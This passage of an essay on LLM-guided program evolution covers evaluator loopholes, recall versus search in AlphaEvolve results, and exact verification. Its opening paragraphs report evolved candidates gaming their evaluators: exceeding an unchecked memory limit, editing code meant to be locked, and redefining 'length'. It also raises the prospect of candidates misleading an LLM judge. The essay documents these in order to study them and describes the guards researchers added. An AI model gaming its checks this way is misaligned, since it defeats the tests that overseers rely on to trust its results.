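*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that decide what a language model drops from its working memory when space runs short. One evolved program got around the memory limit because the evaluator never checked how many items it kept. The researchers added that check, corrected the programs and tested them again. In another run, a candidate changed code that was supposed to be locked. Markers in the file showed which part the model could edit, but the software did not enforce them and the standard prompt did not mention them. The researchers discarded that candidate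 and reported an earlier one.

Candidates written in a general programming language can also exploit loopholes that Koza's circuits could not, because theircuit-building instructions had no way to affect the simulator. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve, one user recalls a program that defined its own list type and changed what "length" meant. The mathematicians had a critique agent, a language model that looked for common loopholes in the evaluator before a run. It caught many, but new ones still often appeared during the search.

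A single exploit can spoil a whole run, because its high score makes it a parent of many later candidates. The system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) therefore has a second agent read the code of each candidate that passes, and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents. This agent can judge intent, which a numerical score doesn't measure. But it is also a language model, and the guard puzzle suggests that a search could eventually find candidates that mislead it.

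### Recalled solutions

When Koza's group evolved a lowpass filter, the experimenters knew about Campbell's ladder, but the program that proposed the changes did not contain it. A language model may have been trained on the patent, several textbook explanations and a working implementation. If it then produces the patented design, we can't tell from the score whether the design came from search or memory.

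A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the model recalls the best known answer to a share k of the problems, and the search finds it for a share s of the rest. Then

match rate = k + (1 − k)s

A 75% match rate could mean that the model recalled none of the answers and the search solved three in four problems, or that the model recalled 70% of the answers and the search solved only one in six of the remaining problems.

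The improved results are better evidence of search, since the model couldn't have recalled records that didn't exist yet, though it may have recalled the method. A solution that seems new may also have been published already. *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* reports that Aletheia, a Google research agent, solved 13 problems, nine of which already had solutions in existing research.

Georgiev and colleagues tried several problems with known answers under conditions that made recall easier or harder:

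| Problem | What the model had to go on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hausdorff–Young inequality | A famous inequality in recognizable form | The exact form of the answer, at once or within two rounds |
| Hardy–Littlewood inequality | A reworded version that the model did not connect with the literature | 1.5080, where the true value is 1.5675 |
| Bound on the number of primes | A hidden score with "something to do with number theory" | 0.938, where the best known bound of this type is 0.993 |
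| Fewest triangles | A request for 100 lists of numbers, with no description of the problem | Close to the exact curve, once the score was repaired |
| Tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | A newly published problem | The best possible tiling for every perfect square tested |

The first two rows fit the idea that recall explains much of the success on famous problems. However, the Hardy–Littlewood problem is also harder, because the obvious candidate functions don't give the best value. A fair comparison would use the same problem in a recognizable form and a disguised one.

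Disguises can also fail. In the prime-number experiment, the model identified the Möbius function, a standard tool for studying primes, as important, although the prompt had not named the problem. The researchers also disguised a puzzle about stacking blocks over the edge of a table but left the scoring code visible, and the model derived the correct formula from the code within a round or two.

The triangle result is stronger evidence for search, because the model had no information about what its lists of numbers stood for. The Olympiad problem offers a different safeguard, because it was from that summer and the models had probably not been trained on a solution. The researchers wrote the guard puzzle themselves because Gemini, the model behind AlphaEvolve, seemed to have learned the answers to several published puzzles.

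When a solution appears also helps show whether the search found it or the model recalled it. If the model's first attempt is already right, the evolutionary search contributed nothing. By contrast, AlphaEvolve needed about ten hours to match the best known arrangements of up to about 300 electrons on a sphere. A model is unlikely to have memorized hundreds of coordinates, and a recalled arrangement would have appeared sooner, though the model probably did recall how to write a good optimizer.

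Leaving a paper out of the prompt is a weak restriction, because the paper may be in the model's training data. The four-dimensional construction, for example, was published in 2021, so AlphaEvolve's near-copy could be partly recalled from training. The cleanest test would use a model trained only on text from before the invention. If a model trained on nothing later than 1916 evolved Campbell's ladder, the result would be comparable with Koza's.

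### What exact checking can and cannot settle

Many of the exploits above depended on approximation. Computers normally round numbers, and a search can accumulate rounding errors that improve its score. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues wrote a fast verifier that rounded and a slower one that used exact fractions. For the touching spheres, they let the search reach a total overlap below about 10⁻²⁰, then showed mathematically that an exact arrangement must exist nearby.

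Formal proof is a stronger check because it rules out rounding errors and untested cases. In a three-dimensional version of the finite-space problem, AlphaEvolve found a construction that seemed to work for infinitely many sizes. A second system, Deep Think, derived a formula for the construction's size and a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In four and five dimensions, the proofs were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked them by hand.

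Exact checking can also work for hardware. AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips. According to Google DeepMind, the new circuit had to pass rigorous checks for correctness, and Google included it in an upcoming chip. The old circuit already defined what the new one had to compute, so nobody had to write a new specification. The designer of a new analog amplifier has no such reference. A proof could guarantee that the amplifier's equations meet every written requirement, but it would not cover drift with temperature unless someone had written a requirement for it.

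A correct proof or an exact score can therefore apply to a different problem from the one intended. The Olympiad problem is to find the fewest rectangles that can cover a 2,025-by-2,025 grid except for one square in each row and column. An easy method takes 4,048 rectangles and the best takes 2,112. The prompt specified a program that worked for grids of any size, but the evaluator tested only grids whose side length was a perfect square, such as 2,025. The evolved program's tilings passed an exact check and were optimal for those sizes, but the program was unreliable for others.

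AlphaEvolve also searched for sets of numbers whose sums and products are both few. Mathematicians want to know how the number of sums and products grows with N, the size of the set, when N is very large. AlphaEvolve found sets that seemed to beat the known growth rate of N^1.5. The counts were correct, but Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage would vanish for large enough sets, because it depended on log log N being small. That quantity grows very slowly, from about 2.3 for the sets they tested, which had some 30,000 numbers, to only 5.4 for a set of 10¹⁰⁰.

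Sometimes the search exposes a mistake in the statement instead. Georgiev and colleagues believed they knew exactly which pairs of constants made an inequality true for all polynomials whose roots sum to zero. They asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding a counterexample for every other pair. For some pairs it found none, and the researchers realized they had overlooked a consequence of the condition on the roots. They corrected their conjecture, and another mathematician later proved the two new inequalities.
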